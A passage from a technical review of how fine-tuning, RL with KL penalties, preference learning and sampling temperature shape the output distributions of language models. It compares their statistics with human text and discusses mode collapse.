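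Experiments support the SFT part of the argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of tuning examples that contained facts new to the model and tested the model on questions without reference text. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it could already recall. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. This suggests that stopping training early would avoid some of that rise.

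According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work also found that tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their tuning data were answered. This fits the argument but weakens the conclusion that only RL can help. If a developer first tests which facts the base model can recall, and writes "I don't know" as the answer to questions about the rest, SFT should teach the model to say so when it doesn't know.

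One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the SFT models made up facts less often than both the base models and the models trained with RLHF. Another replied that the advantage over RLHF was small and held only for the largest model. Either way, these results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that SFT causes hallucination and RLHF cures it. A third commenter argued that tuning all of a model's weights also changes its stored knowledge, much as pretraining does, so the model might learn the new facts. The 2024 experiments suggest that it does, but slowly and with side effects.

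The problem gets worse when the examples come from a stronger model, as they do in many SFT collections. Suppose a teacher model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 20, while the student knows 60, of which 50 are among the teacher's 80. For 30 questions, the student learns to state answers that it cannot recall. For another 10, it learns to say "I don't know" although it could have answered. So 40 of the 100 examples teach it the wrong habit, even though the teacher responded appropriately to every question. Goldberg predicted both errors for the open models that developers were training on ChatGPT's outputs in 2023. The student would learn to follow instructions as its teacher does, but would not become as reliable.

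*Gradual Learning* (2024) cites an earlier study in which models learned mainly the style of their tuning data and little of its factual content. That finding concerns SFT in general and does not directly test copying a stronger model, but it fits the slow learning of new facts in the 2024 experiments. A few thousand examples can teach a model how an expert's answer usually begins, how long it runs and how certain it sounds, because these features recur in every example, while each birth year may appear only once.

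## How sampling temperature trades one human statistic for another

A temperature that makes a language model match people on one statistic usually makes it differ from them on another. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with exactly the probability it has learned, so one would expect a model trained on human text to be most human-like at that setting. Users usually choose a lower temperature or cut off improbable tokens. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a guide to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommends a temperature of 0.6 and two cut-offs for the mode in which the model reasons before answering. Such settings suppress the rare mistakes that spoil the rest of a long text, but they also make common choices more common than they are in human text.

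### What a lower temperature does to one word

Suppose people finish the sentence "She poured herself a cup of" with "coffee" 50% of the time, "tea" 30%, "water" 15% and "cocoa" 5%. A model has learned these proportions almost perfectly, but it spreads 2% of its probability evenly over 20,000 tokens that nobody would write there. Its probabilities at three temperatures are:

| Next token | People | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 0.875 | Model, T = 0.7 |
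|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 50% | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| tea | 30% | 29% | 30% | 28% |
| water | 15% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| cocoa | 5% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| all 20,000 others | 0% | 2% | 0.33% | 0.009% |
| Entropy in bits | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.43 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 removes nearly all the probability of a one-in-a-million token. If every position in a text were like this one, an implausible token would appear in 98% of 200-token passages at temperature 1, but in fewer than 2% at 0.7. The lower temperature also cuts cocoa's share by more than half and raises coffee's to nine percentage points above the human figure.

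At a temperature of 0.875, the model's entropy equals people's, but only because two errors cancel. Coffee is still too common, and nearly half of all 200-token passages would still contain an implausible token.

Truncation removes improbable tokens completely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, p = 0.95 keeps exactly the four drinks, and rescaling then restores the human proportions. With p = 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps only coffee, tea and water, so the model never writes "cocoa". A cut-off that suits this sentence may be wrong for another. After "They named the baby", people choose among thousands of names. If the model again gave 2% of its probability to implausible tokens, p = 0.95 would remove them together with the rarest names,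 which make up about 3% of what people write.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that truncation, which discards tokens below a probability threshold, can guarantee that every token the model produces has some chance of occurring in human text. This helps explain why truncation prevents gibberish. However, it also discards some tokens that people do write.

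### Human text is not the most probable text

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues tested greedy decoding in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), using GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). They gave the model the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method they compared.

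The greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human text. 74% of them ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Each repetition made the phrase more probable, so a model that always chose the most probable token kept repeating it. Beam search, which compares several possible continuations to find a more probable text overall, gave a perplexity of 1.48 and ended in a loop 29% of the time. NVIDIA warns that greedy decoding can also make Qwen3, a newer model, repeat itself endlessly.

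At temperature 1, GPT-2's passages had a perplexity of 22.73, far above the human level. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. At temperature 0.9, perplexity fell to 10.25, below the human level, and the share of passages ending in a loop roughly tripled, to 0.66%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came closer to the human perplexity, at 13.13, and 0.36% of its passages ended in a loop.

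Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people do not write the most probable text because, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, speakers avoid stating the obvious. They conjectured that models trained to predict one word at a time would have trouble capturing this, even if they were larger. People probably do avoid the obvious, but that isn't needed to explain the result. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody would expect to see it, because there are vastly more sequences with about 60 heads, even though each one is less probable. In the same way, even a perfect model of human writing could give its highest probability to a text that people almost never write, so the problem comes from searching for that text instead of sampling.

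Meister and colleagues proposed that each word in natural text carries a typical amount of information, meaning its surprisal is close to the entropy of the prediction at that point. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) makes a similar proposal for whole texts. In human texts from three tasks, the difference between surprisal and entropy clustered around zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because average surprisal equals entropy whenever a model's probabilities are correct.

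Their sampling method keeps tokens, starting with the one whose surprisal is closest to the entropy, until their combined probability reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.95, it would keep the same four drinks as nucleus sampling. With τ = 0.2, it would keep only tea, whose surprisal of 1.77 bits is closest to the model's entropy of 2.04 bits, even though coffee is more common.

When GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on human stories, used the method with τ = 0.2, people gave its stories an average rating of 4.15, compared with 4.12 for human stories, a difference that could easily be noise. But its MAUVE score, which measures similarity to the human distribution, was only 0.78, the lowest of any reported setting. At temperature 1, the rating was 4.13 and MAUVE was 0.95. People can therefore rate a model's individual stories as highly as human ones even if the stories as a whole match the human distribution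 poorly.

### Matching one statistic at a time

One can also work in reverse and estimate which temperature best fits a text that people wrote. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) finds the temperature at which a given model would make the text most probable. With Qwen3 14B Base and 300 texts from each of nine collections, the average estimated temperature ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. Wikipedia averaged 1.06 and poetry 1.01.

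A value of 1.10 means that jokes contain improbable words somewhat more often than this model's probabilities imply. Mikhaylovskiy concludes that creative text requires a flatter distribution, though the estimates do not measure creativity directly. More importantly, all nine values are close to 1, so the model's probabilities are spread about as widely as they should be when it only reads human text. The case for a lower temperature therefore comes from the errors that accumulate when the model continues its own text.

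Lowering the temperature to correct those errors makes human text less probable under the model, because training already gives the model's predictions roughly the spread that best fits human text. Cao and colleagues measured this effect at temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. As the temperature fell, the entropy of the generated text fell, but the models' surprisal on human text rose. The temperature at which entropy and surprisal matched was similar for small and large models.

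Other statistics match human text at different temperatures. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) compared 2,000 human texts from eleven domains with texts that Llama-3.2-3B generated from the same prompts under 37 sampling settings. The Zipf exponent, which measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to rarer ones, was 1.20 for human text, 1.19 for the model at temperature 0.9 and 1.12 at temperature 1. Perplexity was 14.3 for human text, 11.1 for the model at temperature 0.9 and 38.1 at temperature 1, so the model matches human perplexity somewhere between those two temperatures.

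They also measured the average number of tokens before a text's vocabulary becomes too repetitive. The human average was 95, while the model's was 70 at temperature 0.9 and 121 at temperature 1. At 1.1 it rose to 685 as the text became nonsense, so a higher score on this measure is not always an improvement. A fourth statistic, the rate at which new words appear as texts get longer, was too high at every temperature they tried.

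One form of truncation, η-sampling, did better than any of these temperatures on several measures at once. It discards tokens whose probability is below a small threshold, which depends on the entropy at that point. At its mildest setting, texts ran for 93 tokens before becoming too repetitive, and the Zipf exponent was 1.18, but perplexity was still too high, at 17.4. This suggests that, at least for this model, removing the least probable tokens distorts the text's statistics less than sharpening the whole distribution does.

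Earlier work found the same dependence on sampling. In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018), text from an older type of neural network matched the Zipf exponent of Charles Dickens's writing at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) reports that, for models trained on Wikipedia, nucleus sampling reproduced the relation between text length and vocabulary better than plain sampling. *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) reports that in newer models the two laws hold only in a narrow range of temperatures. The best temperature was close to 1 for most base models and higher for instruction-tuned ones, which fits the evidence that instruction tuning narrows a model's distribution.

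Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, examined longer-range patterns in text, including how surprisal in one part relates to surprisal much later. The values fell in a narrow range for natural language but varied widely for model output.

### Repeated openings and stray characters

Few of these studies fine-tuned a model on human text and then varied the temperature. Rosmine did so in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, training Qwen3 models of three sizes on 185,000 texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Other language models cleaned the pages and wrote a prompt for each one. Most prompts came with an outline of the page's content. Rosmine then compared the tuned models' output with 2,000 held-out human texts.

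Two simple measures show the trade-off: the share of texts in which at least three consecutive sentences start with the same word, and the share that contain non-English characters.

| Source of texts | Repeated sentence openings | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT, T = 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| SFT, T = 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT, T = 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT, T = 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.45% |

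Human writers repeat sentence openings mostly in lists, such as a series of questions that begin with "How". In one sample about the economist Adam Smith at temperature 0.7, all but two sentences began with "Smith's". At temperature 1, the output for the same prompt suddenly included a Chinese character meaning "to wipe", followed by the Korean for "huh?".

If repeated openings were the only measure, the best temperature would be just below 1, but roughly a third of the texts contain stray characters there. Stray characters would fall to the human level only at temperatures below 0.7, and at 0.7 more than half of the texts already have repeated openings. A rate of one stray token in about 2,200 would be enough to put stray characters in 36% of texts of 1,000 tokens.

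The best temperature also differed among the three main measures. The distance between human and model word frequencies was smallest at temperature 1. MMD, which compares content through embeddings, was best at lower temperatures, as was a score based on GPT-5.4-mini's choices between a human text and a model text for the same prompt. This score is twice the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini chose the model text, so 1 means that it chose each equally often. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this score was best at 0.7. Yet even at 0.8, the model used "the" 19% more often than people, "is" 44% more often and "was" 49% more often, and it used rarer words less often.

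Rosmine's proposed remedy, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), trains a model to match the distribution of texts as a whole instead of individual examples. Rosmine compared DFT with the best SFT result on each measure, chosen separately across learning rates, training variants and sampling settings. This favours SFT, because no single SFT model achieved all of those results, while DFT had to use one model with fixed settings. The 14-billion-parameter DFT model still reached an MMD of 0.018, compared with 0.037 for SFT. The judge preferred its text to the human text in 40% of comparisons, compared with about 25% for SFT (judge scores of 0.80 and 0.49). The improvement in word frequencies was small, with a distance of 0.0036 compared with 0.0039, and the smallest DFT model did slightly worse than SFT on this measure.

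DFT also came close to people on repeated openings, at 18.6%. It scored worse than SFT on BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the human text for the same prompt. This may not be a real weakness, because a bland text can share many common phrases with a human one. SFT got its best BLEU score when sampling from only the two most probable tokens at each step, at temperature 0.8. Those texts used "It is a" 520 times, compared with 42 for DFT.

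The improvement is large, but it did not eliminate the trade-off. Non-English characters appeared in 8.1% of DFT texts, more than in SFT texts at temperature 0.8 and about 80 times the human rate. Rosmine offers DFT as a training service and has not disclosed how it works, so other researchers cannot reproduce it or find out which part of it helps.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. Rosmine first tried base models, but they followed the prompts poorly and scored badly on MMD and with the judge, so the reported results start from models that were already post-trained. Some of the repetition may be left over from that earlier training. But it probably doesn't explain the whole trade-off, because Holtzman and colleagues found that the output of GPT-2, which had no assistant training, was too random at temperature 1 and not random enough at 0.9.

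## What the reinforcement learning objective does to the output distribution

Reinforcement learning (RL) can sharpen a model's output distribution during training, often much more than lowering the temperature does afterwards. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. At common penalty strengths, the model can end up giving an answer 98% of the time when only 60% of raters prefer it. However, answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies at the optimum, and RL sometimes leaves a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does.

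### Reward without a penalty

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability q. Its average reward is

q · r(A) + (1 − q) · r(B)

The average score changes linearly with q, the probability of answering A. If A scores even slightly higher than B, the average is highest at q = 1, so the best model always answers A. With more than two answers, the average is still highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring one.

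*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on which 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A reward model that captures these preferences accurately gives A a slightly higher reward. A language model that maximises this reward never answers B.

If several answers tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is optimal, including one that leaves some of them out. The human division is also optimal, but the objective does not favour it over the others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out that trying a wider range of answers during training would not help, because it would not change which divisions are optimal.

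### The optimum with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RL objective with penalty strength β is

average of r(y) − β · [log Q(y) − log Q₀(y)], over answers y drawn from Q

To find the best Q, define a new distribution from the reference model Q₀:

Q\*(y) = Q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · [log Q\*(y) − log Q₀(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective cancels Q₀ and leaves

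β · log Z − β · KL(Q‖Q\*)

The first term does not depend on Q, and the divergence is zero only if Q equals Q\*, so Q\* is the optimum. Statisticians call Q\* an exponential tilt of the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets Q₀ as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as the evidence and Q\* as the updated belief.

Z cancels when one compares two answers:

Q\*(A) / Q\*(B) = Q₀(A) / Q₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

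Suppose that people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, that the reference model has learned this split, and that A's reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the exponential factor is e², or about 7.4. The ratio rises from 1.5 to about 11, so the model answers A 92% of the time and B 8%. If B has the higher reward instead, the same penalty reverses the human majority:

| β | Share of A if A scores 0.1 more | Share of A if B scores 0.1 more |
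|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.007% |

The model stops short of 100% because going further would raise the penalty more than the reward. At β = 0.05, moving from 60% to 92% raises the average reward by 0.032 and the penalty by 0.013. Going on to 100% would raise the reward by only another 0.008 and the penalty by another 0.013.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so two developers who both set β to 0.05 may change their models by very different amounts.

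The penalty prevents mode collapse only in a very weak sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does prevent collapse, after proving that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. But that probability can be tiny. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, which would in practice never be sampled.

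An RL objective with a KL penalty can also have the human distribution P as its exact optimum. According to the formula, this happens when the reward is r(y) = β · log(P(y)/Q₀(y)). To compute that reward, developers would need to know P(y), how probable each text is among people. The methods under "Training methods that reward matching the human distribution" are attempts to find substitutes.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

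Developers usually fit the RLHF reward to raters' choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The exponential tilt raises the ratio of 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the trained model answers A about 98% of the time. At β = 1, it answers A 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences.

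In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result for both RLHF and DPO. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80% preference becomes 99.9999%. A 51% preference becomes about 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

The same calculation applies to wording. Even if raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the model can end up writing that one almost every time. Slocum and colleagues connect this to the sharp rise of certain words in academic papers after ChatGPT's release. The formula makes such a rise plausible, but it doesn't show that preference training caused it, because instruction data can also favour particular words.

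Choosing β = 1 would preserve the raters' split only if the reference model gave both options equal probability. If it gave A 60%, the majority preference would count twice, and the optimum would give A 69%. If it gave A only 10%, the optimum would give A 14%, even though 60% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias, because it remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early only limits how far the model moves towards the biased optimum.

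Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces a 60/40 preference exactly. For text, an entropy bonus over all possible strings would also reward gibberish, so they restricted the method to responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models remained far from the exact match predicted in theory.

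Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, so that developers can weight entropy separately from closeness to the reference model. Raising the entropy weight acts like raising the temperature on whole texts instead of single tokens. In one of their examples, a DPO model wrote two stories that both featured a "Dr. Amelia" with an ailing father. With the usual token-level temperature set to 1.4, the second story broke down into fragments of code and non-words. Their method gave the doctors different names and relatives and kept the prose readable.

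However, their best results came from a setting between standard RLHF and the one that represents preferences proportionally. They suggest that some disagreement in preference data is noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used. If half of that disagreement came from careless clicking, a model trained to reproduce it would learn the raters' mistakes, and favouring the majority would help.

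Matching preferences also differs from matching what people write. Perhaps 90% of people would end an email with "best wishes", but 60% of raters might prefer a wittier ending when they see the two side by side. A model that matched these raters' preferences exactly would use the witty ending six times as often as people do.

### Equal rewards and the direction of the penalty

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. This often happens in RLVR, where every correct answer typically scores 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose a reference model solves a problem with algebra 30% of the time and with a diagram 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 68%. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 485 million. The wrong answers practically disappear, and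 the model uses algebra about 94% of the time and the diagram about 6%, which keeps the original ratio of 15 to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a flaw because no choice of β makes the rarer correct solution more common relative to the other. This matters to developers who want many different proofs or drug molecules. Keeping the ratio is an advantage for someone who wants to imitate human output, if the reference model learned that ratio from human solutions. But the same optimum removes the mistakes people make, so it would poorly represent the work of a class of students.

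When rewards differ, β determines how much extra reward a rare answer needs to become more probable than a common one. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 1.0 was about seven times less probable under the reference model than an answer with a reward of 0.75. The formula predicts that the two become equally probable at β ≈ 0.13. The higher-reward answer is more probable at lower values of β and less probable at higher ones. Both get substantial probability only when β is near 0.13. When the penalty is weak (low β) and rewards vary, nearly all the probability therefore falls on a single peak.

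GX-Chen and colleagues show that this follows from the penalty's use of reverse KL, the "mode-seeking" direction, only when the model is restricted, like the single bell curve fitted to two peaks earlier. A model flexible enough to reach the target distribution matches all of its peaks under forward or reverse KL, so if it ends up with one peak, the target had only one.

Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one, KL(Q₀‖Q), changes the target to

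Q(y) = β · Q₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, with a 60/40 reference, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05, this gives A 85% instead of 92%. At β = 0.001, it gives A 99.6%. The forward penalty does treat the minority answer better, since 0.4% is vastly more than the share of less than one in 10⁴³ that remains under the reverse penalty. But it still leaves only one substantial peak, and with equal rewards it also keeps the ratios of the reference model.

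The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally probable at the optimum. The algorithm first finds the answer z that the reference model considers most probable among those above a quality threshold. It then gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · (log Q₀(z) − log Q₀(y))

The added term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for z. In the example with the two solution methods, the diagram solution would score 1.135 and the algebraic one 1, and each would make up half of the correct answers.

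They also used MARA to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts. A measure of how many functionally distinct answers the model gave averaged 4.01 before training. It fell to 3.96 with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and rose to 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, remained below its original level in every trained version. MARA also aims to produce all good answers equally often. If people strongly prefer one of them, that is no more human than concentrating on a single answer.

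### How training can narrow a model beyond the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case in which the optimum should preserve some variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the standard RL runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often. The base model's preference for 1 could explain such a complete collapse only if it almost never produced a 2, so the training process probably contributed.

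Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a model that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If p is the probability of an outcome, and its advantage a is its reward minus the model's current average, then

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

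The probabilities appear on the right-hand side of the equation because the model samples common outcomes more often. Suppose it answers A 30% of the time, B 20%, and something wrong the other 50%, with A and B equally correct. A and B have the same advantage, but A gets the larger update, so its lead over B grows. According to the equation, A's share of the correct answers rises from 60% to 83% by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1% of all answers, and to 93% by the time they have fallen to 0.1%.

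Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising average reward inevitably leads to collapse, even when answers earn equal rewards. This needs some qualification, because if every possible answer scored the same, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The drift also slows as wrong answers become rare. A KL penalty changes the optimum to the exponential tilt, which keeps equally good answers in the same ratio as in the reference model, although a weak penalty may correct the drift only slowly. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty works against collapse, but argue that developers must then tune it carefully.

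Their solution, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have, so the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. The algorithm samples a group of answers and estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the group. They tested it in a simulated grid with several equally good destinations. In two dimensions, GRPO concentrated on one destination, while the scaled version found all of them and reduced the distance from the target distribution by about 90%. In four dimensions, the reduction was only about 30%.

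The method also requires someone to decide what counts as the same outcome. This is easy for random numbers. But if a model writes sixteen essays, no two will be identical, so each has an estimated probability of 1/16, and dividing by that probability favours none of them. To correct a bias towards happy endings, a developer would first have to sort the essays by their endings.

### Rewards for single answers

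Suppose a user asks for a random number between 0 and 100. Both 97 and 42 are acceptable answers. A model that always answers 97 is failing at the task, but we can only detect this by sampling it many times.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, pointed out in a discussion of the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* that an RLHF reward depends only on the prompt and one answer, so it cannot reflect a preference about how often the model gives that answer. He added that people do care about this, because many copies of a model talk to many users. If a thousand people ask for a story idea, a slightly less charming idea may be more valuable than the thousandth copy of the best one.

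Christiano thought that a model could still learn to answer randomly in the limit, but that this might take orders of magnitude more labels. A rough calculation supports this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, n comparisons between two equally good numbers leave a typical error of about 2/√n in the estimated reward gap. At β = 0.05, keeping the ratio of the two numbers' probabilities within about 10% of its correct value requires an error of at most 0.005, which takes about 160,000 comparisons. Only about 400 would be needed at β = 1.

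The post compared two OpenAI models on the random-number prompt. The base model, davinci, spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. The tuned model, text-davinci-002, gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. With other wordings, the tuned model's most likely number was often different, but that number's probability was usually between about 10% and 70%. The post originally attributed this to RLHF, then added a correction that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, although its training used the same human feedback data. The experiment therefore shows that tuning on human feedback can produce the failure Christiano described, but not that RL is necessary for it.

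Christiano does not think that concentrating on one answer is generally a fault. If a model is 80% confident that a claim is true, users want it to say "probably" every time, not "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. Where variety is useful, he would rather reward it than keep the model close to web text. This is reasonable for an assistant, but a simulation of survey respondents needs the opposite, since 80% of them may really say "yes" and 20% "no".

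### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far the reward has been either correct or equal for equally good answers. Raters may also systematically prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias" and connect it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and find easy to process. They model the reward as

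r(y) = usefulness of y + α · log Q₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias and the reference model's probability stands in for familiarity. Inserting this into the exponential tilt gives

Q\*(y) ∝ Q₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(usefulness of y / β)

When answers are equally useful, only the first factor matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. This affects jokes and stories most, because many different ones are about equally good.

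Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but could differ in overall helpfulness. Raters favoured the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

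The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. Although the answers compared were equally correct, the more probable one may also have been clearer. The estimate also used log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. At β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7, while first dividing it by the length of a 200-token answer would give about 1.03. Typicality bias helps explain why models favour conventional answers, but we cannot tell from these numbers how much of the collapse it causes.

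More data would not necessarily remove the bias toward predictable text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because raters really do prefer such text. Replacing human raters with models may not remove it either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Its own experiments suggest that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable text when judging. Some of this preference is probably sensible, because very improbable text is often defective.

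Zhang and colleagues also found that a prompt can recover some of the lost variety. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompts. The tuned models could therefore still produce many of the less typical answers, though they rarely did when someone asked for only one.

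### When RL stays closer to the base model than SFT

RL can change a model's distribution less than SFT does, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found on several tasks in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, once with SFT and once with RL. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models did nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while the SFT models had lost much of their earlier ability. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task, and RL produced smaller divergences.

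They explain this with a simpler task, in which a small network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so any even number is correct for a 4. Suppose that, when given a 4, the network initially answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% of the time, and an odd digit the other 40%. RL can reach perfect accuracy by removing the odd answers, which leaves 83% for "4" and 17% for "8". This moves the model only 0.51 nats from its starting point, the least possible for perfect accuracy. SFT on a dataset that always uses the label "8" also produces perfect accuracy, but moves the model 2.3 nats.

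Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with such a reward selects the successful distribution closest to the starting one. Their proof treats training as alternately keeping the correct answers and refitting the model to them, which preserves the correct answers' relative probabilities. In the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, gradient steps instead increase the lead of the more common correct answer. The results on the numbers 1 and 2 suggest that actual training can do this too. RL can still leave the model closer to its starting point than SFT does, because even a narrowed set of the model's own answers may differ less from its original output than someone else's answers do.

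The crucial difference was which texts the model trained on. When Shenfeld and colleagues sampled answers from the model and applied SFT to the correct ones, the model stayed nearly as close to its original distribution as it did with GRPO. When the model instead learned from fixed outside examples, including incorrect ones it was trained to avoid, the result was like that of ordinary SFT. In the digit task, the model forgot even less after SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence than after RL. A developer can therefore get much of this benefit without RL by choosing examples that the model was already likely to produce.

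Staying close to the starting model preserves human statistics only if that model had them. The Qwen model in these experiments was already an assistant, and the experiments did not compare its output with human text. If the starting model's output differs from that of the people it should imitate, the model has to change. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can begin either less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that SFT can bring them closer to it in either case.

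## Which training stage reduces output diversity

The post-training stage that reduces diversity most differs between models. In one line of open models, SFT on text from two other language models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference tuning removed another 4%. In other models, preference tuning caused most of the loss. RL applied directly to a base model removed little diversity, partly because it changed little else about the model. How much diversity a stage removes seems to depend on where its training examples come from and how varied the model's output still is when the stage begins. In most of these experiments, other models wrote the SFT examples, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of SFT on human-written text.

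### A collapse first blamed on RLHF

The argument over what reduces output diversity began in 2022 with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that often gave 97 when asked for a random number. Many people blamed RLHF until OpenAI explained that it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

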